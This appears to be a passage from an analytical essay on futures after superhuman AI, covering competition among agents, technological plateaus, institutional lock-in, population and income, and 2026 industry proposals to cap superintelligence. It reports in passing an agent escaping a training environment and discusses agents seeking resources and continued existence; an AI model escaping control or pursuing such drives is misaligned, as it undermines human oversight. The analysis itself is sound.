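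This argument needs several agents that compete for a long time. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) sets out two assumptions that lead people to expect a single dominant agent instead: that an AI could keep improving itself far beyond human abilities, and that better technology concentrates power. If both are right, one agent's aims could shape the future with no competitors to correct them. Vinge raised a different difficulty in a 1996 essay, which is that superhuman minds might merge and split so freely that the losers of a competition became part of the winners, as a defunct company's knowledge can live on in other firms. Selection would still favour some ways of thinking over others, but not necessarily any lasting individuals.

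Energy, materials and continued existence are useful for most aims, so an agent might seek them whatever else it wants. Steve Omohundro made a well-known argument of this kind in a paper on the "drives" of AI systems. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines it as one of five predictions. The argument gives a reason to expect many agents, but not all, to gather resources. An agent that wanted to solve one problem and then switch itself off would need only enough resources to do that. The argument also assumes that agents have aims, so it doesn't cover Roden's hyperplastic agent, if such an agent is possible.

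### If nothing can be known, can anyone predict doom?

Someone who holds that nothing can be known about the world after a singularity cannot also predict abundance, extinction or a plateau. They can't even predict that the world will look very different, since superhuman minds might prefer to live somewhere else and leave human affairs alone. Vinge suggested in 1998 that they might like the surface of a neutron star.

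Complete ignorance about the world after a singularity does not supply a neutral probability of human extinction, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the only two are extinction and survival, equal odds put extinction at 50%. Dividing survival into two cases, with and without human control of the future, lowers that to 33%. A person who gives extinction a high probability therefore needs a reason, such as that most aims a machine could have would lead it to use resources that people need. This may be a good reason, but it is a claim about the world after a singularity, so a person who relies on it can't also hold that nothing about that world can be predicted.

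Vinge's essay contains several claims about the world after a singularity. He wrote that superhuman minds would probably communicate at widely varying speeds and that human extinction was one possible result. He is consistent if he meant these as scenarios, since a person can describe possibilities without knowing which will come true. He treated the conjectures in his 1998 replies this way, and said that they were not consistent when taken together. But he contradicts himself if he also holds that our models fail completely, because he drew the scenarios from those models.

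The milder claim avoids the problem. Someone who holds it can say that physics will still limit a civilisation's growth, that its culture will be very hard to understand, and that nobody knows whether it will be good for people. They can also accept the argument for a final plateau, because it depends on physical limits and not on what superhuman minds would think. Anyone who believes in an absolute horizon has to give up the plateau along with every other forecast.

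### Which statements have the best support?

From best to least supported:

1. *No civilisation will send signals faster than light or get unlimited computation from limited energy.* Well-tested physics rules both out, however intelligent the civilisation is.

2. *The use of matter and energy will not grow exponentially forever.* This follows from the speed limit and from the finite amount of matter within reach. It is slightly less certain because it also depends on theories about the universe as a whole.

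3. *If many agents copy themselves and compete for a long time, those that do so most successfully will become more common.* This is arithmetic as long as the differences between them persist. Whether there will be many competing agents is unknown.

4. *A very capable agent with a known aim will usually achieve it.* Experience with chess players and other experts supports this where the aim is possible and the opposition is weaker. It says little about how the agent will do it.

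5. *Some powerful agents will gather far more energy and materials than people use today.* These are useful for most aims, and a single ambitious agent would be enough to make the statement true. But powerful agents could all have modest aims, or agree to limit themselves.

6. *The values of those who build the first superhuman minds will shape the future.* Bostrom's tracks and Kurzweil's hope of continuity both depend on this. It requires the builders to pass on their values successfully and the machines to keep them.

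7. *Technologies will arrive on particular dates after superhuman minds take over research.* The curves behind such dates record the work of human researchers, and nobody has data on how fast their successors would work.

8. *Life after the singularity will be wonderful, or terrible.* This depends on unknown aims, and perhaps on kinds of experience for which people have no concepts. Analogies with goldfish or the rise of humankind can suggest possibilities, but they give no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

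## What would a lasting technological plateau be like?

A civilization on a lasting technological plateau could be rich or poor, with one fixed political order or thousands of changing ones. The end of technological progress would not by itself stop population growth or political and cultural change. The main accounts differ mostly on whether anyone could permanently limit births and conflict.

### Why the end can be easier to predict than the path

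Constraints can determine where a civilisation ends up even if nobody can predict the path it takes. For example, its final energy supply depends on how many stars it can reach, not on the order in which it invents things.

This works only if there is a single state to settle into. Under the logistic equation dx/dt = x(1 − x), any positive starting value leads to 1. An extra factor changes that:

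dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.3)

Suppose settlements tend to copy one another in whether they limit births. If 31% of them have a limit at the start, the share rises towards 100%, but if 29% have one, it falls towards zero. Both end states are stable, so someone who knew the equation for how the share changes, but not the starting share, could only narrow the future down to two possibilities.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a larger case, in which people divide up the star systems. Physics limits how many stars there are to share but doesn't determine who gets them. The owners could later trade some or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

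### Four causes of a plateau

Technology could stop improving because it has reached the limits of physics, because research no longer yields enough to be worth the effort, because nobody wants anything better, or because people have agreed to stop.

A plateau at the limits of physics would last longest, because no invention could exceed those limits. It would end only if physicists had misjudged them, or if the civilisation collapsed or ran out of energy.

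Research can stop being profitable well before technology reaches its physical limits, but a larger economy can profit from smaller improvements. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a discovery that raised it by 0.001% would be worth $1.2 billion a year. An economy a million times larger would earn the same from an improvement a million times smaller. Unless the cost of discoveries rose faster than the economy grew, a huge civilisation would keep funding some research until it was close to those limits. A small one might give up much earlier, then start again if machines made research cheaper.

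Weak demand has held back individual products, such as faster airliners, but it is a poor explanation for a permanent halt in all technology. Everyone would have to lose interest and never regain it. If even one group wanted better weapons or longer lives, it could resume research, and its rivals might have to follow.

An agreement to stop has the same weakness. If it has a chance p of breaking down in any year, the chance that it lasts T years is (1 − p)^T. At 1% a year, that is 37% for a century and 0.004% for a thousand years. An even chance of lasting 10,000 years, more than twice as long as any government has lasted, would require a yearly risk below 0.007%.

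### Could companies agree to limit AI?

AI companies began to discuss a limit of this kind in late 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They argue that even an AI with the right aims could be dangerous, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Companies would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. The test for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

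The proposal would produce a series of pauses, not a permanent plateau. Altman and Brockman expect the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The limit is r × H, where H is human ability and r is the permitted ratio, and it stops rising only if neither r nor H can grow enough to raise it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That may be right in the long run, but even a few years' delay could help if safety researchers need the time. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for an outright ban, which would create a real plateau in AI for as long as governments enforced it.

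OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, p is the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Then:

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct continuation a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

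Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but sees serious problems with a limit on loss. The score covers only pre-training, so it misses much of what makes models capable. Companies could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which the score doesn't measure. Each company also measures loss on its own data. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that people can therefore compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

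Enforcement is a larger gap. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The pauses so far have been voluntary. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next pre-training run.

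A limit on AI alone would also become harder to enforce as computers improved. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 1.7 years, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in 17 years, even without better software. Far more organisations could then afford to break the agreement. A lasting limit would have to cover chips and research too, or give inspectors a reliable way to find large groups of chips.

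### Would people be rich or poor?

Hanson (2009), in *This is the Dream Time*, argues that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence. He assumes that discoveries will eventually become rare, slowing growth, and that people will stay free to have as many children as they want. People in rich countries now have few children on average, but groups such as the Hutterites grow much faster. Hanson expects such groups to outgrow the economy eventually, unless "strong central controls" prevent it.

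On a plateau, even very slow population growth is enough to produce this result. Suppose a civilisation has been expanding at the speed of light for 10,000 years and average income is 100 times subsistence. Its resources keep growing with the cube of time, as in the earlier model of expansion, and its population grows by 0.1% a year. After another s years, income as a multiple of subsistence is:

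100 × (1 + s/10,000)³ × e^(−0.001s)

Income falls to subsistence level after about 6,000 years. With 30-year generations and no change in lifespans, that rate of population growth requires only about 2.06 surviving children per couple.

A commenter on the essay objects that rulers would probably restrict births where these caused problems, so some regions would be poor and others rich. This is plausible, but most people could still be poor. If two regions have equal resources, and people live at subsistence in one and at 100 times subsistence in the other, 99% of people live in the poor region. Hanson's conclusion fails only if nearly every region limits births, or if the regions without limits control very few resources.

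Hanson predicts that these people will be "basically happy". He thinks they will see our era as a brief "dreamtime", when people were rich enough to survive acting on false beliefs and on values that did not help them reproduce. Rapid change also makes false beliefs easier to hold, because almost any idea seems possible. As growth slows and incomes fall, competition should remove the most harmful of these beliefs. But competition favours useful behaviour, which doesn't always require true beliefs. Hanson says that our hunting ancestors had many illusions that did them little harm, so our descendants could keep plenty of harmless ones.

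### What would there be left to do?

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts from much more favourable assumptions: people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it creates. At technological maturity, machines would do everything useful, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality", and people could reshape human nature as they liked. Their remaining problem would be finding a purpose.

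The Astral Codex Ten essay *Book Review: Deep Utopia* calls most earlier utopias "shallow", because people in them still face scarcity and disease but deal with them better. Bostrom's utopia goes further, making more than paid work unnecessary. Hammerton's *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) explains that AI could also do better at almost anything people do to enrich their own lives. Someone who runs to keep fit, for example, could get the same benefit from a treatment.

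Some purposes would survive better technology because it matters who fulfils them. Computers have been able to beat the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still play, since a machine's win doesn't give them the experience of playing. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* lists several of Bostrom's suggestions, including honouring ancestral traditions and a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs you personally to do something. People might also alter their minds so that they no longer missed having a purpose, but technology can't settle whether that would be a good life.

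Arena Magazine objects that people who keep their present biology and desires would not rule such a world. Bostrom's assumption that human nature becomes malleable strengthens this objection. If people can redesign themselves and some designs reproduce faster, the population will gradually come to consist of those designs. A life of leisure can last only if institutions limit this competition or protect those who choose not to compete.

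### Could politics and values stay fixed?

Politics and culture have changed greatly during past periods of slow technological change. Between the years 1 and 1500, world output grew extremely slowly by modern standards, yet the western Roman Empire fell, Islam spread across three continents and the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could make institutions far more stable. Past institutions often changed because leaders died, their successors had different values or subordinates rebelled. AIs need not age, and a government that relied on loyal AIs would depend much less on human cooperation. They conclude that if the world's major powers created such an institution and gave it enough force to defend itself, it could pursue the same aims for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

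Digital copies make this more plausible because they can correct one another. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of its founding values, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of corruption in any year. Once a year, it restores damaged copies to match the majority. This can fail only if at least five copies go wrong in the same year, which has a probability of about:

126 × 0.001^5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^−13

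Over a billion years, the chance of failure is about 0.01%. With only three copies, the chance would be about three in a million per year, and the institution would probably lose its values within a few hundred thousand years.

The calculation is valid only if errors occur independently. A software fault or a political decision could change every copy at once, and later readers could interpret an unchanged text differently. The institution might guard against reinterpretation by storing AIs that understood the founders and consulting these AIs later, but they would need protection too.

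*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a technological plateau would itself help rulers keep power. New inventions have often destabilised governments, and at technological maturity there would be few left to make. Better forecasting would prevent some of the mistakes that make rulers lose power. If defence also became permanently stronger than attack, rivals could not remove whoever was in charge.

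Lock-in could also cause a plateau, because an institution this stable could enforce a ban on research for far longer than any government today could. The level of technology would then depend on what the founders had allowed, and could be far below the physical limits.

Hanson has since become less confident that civilisation will settle down. In *dreamtime drift*, written fifteen years after the original essay, he says he had not thought enough about how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he expects our civilisation to fall and others to replace it, perhaps built by descendants of the Amish and Haredim (strictly observant Jews). More recently, he has warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find new ways to drive adaptation. This conflicts with his earlier picture of "slow stable adaptive eons". If each fall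 destroyed enough knowledge, technology might never reach a lasting plateau.

### Would society become simpler?

Modis forecasts that society will become less complex as major innovations become less important and less frequent. He expects the milestones around 2050 to add less complexity than AI, but more than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor combined. He also links complexity to population growth. On his curve, the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, and complexity follows 23 to 25 years later, about as long as a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. He worries that societies may fare worse as complexity falls and suggests that simpler lifestyles could soften the decline.

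This link with births holds only while people do most of the innovating, which may change if AI takes over research.

A society that stopped innovating could still have a complex culture, with millions of languages, legal systems and styles of music. On a complete plateau, complexity in Modis's sense would be close to zero because it is a rate of change.

Hanson expects great variety, because people who spread across space and redesign their minds and bodies would split into many local cultures. But in Modis's analogy, coffee and cream end up as a uniform mixture. The size of the galaxy favours Hanson's view, because messages would travel too slowly to keep distant cultures alike. Settlements could still stay alike without communicating if they all started with the same values and corrected copying errors as Finnveden and colleagues imagine.

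### Which premise decides?

| Account | Main premise | Population and income | Politics and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| *This is the Dream Time* | Nobody can limit births everywhere | Population outgrows resources, and most people live near subsistence | Many local cultures, which competition shapes |
| *Deep Utopia* | People govern superintelligence well | Great wealth without work | People choose their own natures and purposes |
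| *AGI and Lock-in* | A dominant institution can preserve its values and defend itself | Depend on the institution's values | Institutions and values stay fixed for very long periods |
| Modis | Innovation follows population growth | Population levels off | Less new structure appears over time |

Hanson and Bostrom disagree about income, and which of them is right depends on whether institutions can permanently limit population growth, which physics doesn't determine. If 100 billion people have no more children than they need to replace themselves, they can stay rich on a plateau for as long as their resources last.

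Hanson thinks universal coordination will be much harder in the distant future, when people are far apart. This is a good reason to doubt that scattered settlements could agree on a limit later, but the lock-in argument requires only one agreement, made before people spread out. The settlers could then take the institution with them. Forethought estimates an over one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years, so the period in which such an agreement is possible could begin soon.

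There might also be several locked-in institutions with conflicting values, a case a reader raises in reply to Forethought. If defence were much easier than attack, each could keep its own territory. Some could limit births and stay rich while others grew until most of their people were near subsistence, so Bostrom's and Hanson's worlds could exist side by side. If attack were easier, the institutions that put the most resources into fighting would tend to conquer the rest, and a rich society could survive only if it could defend itself.
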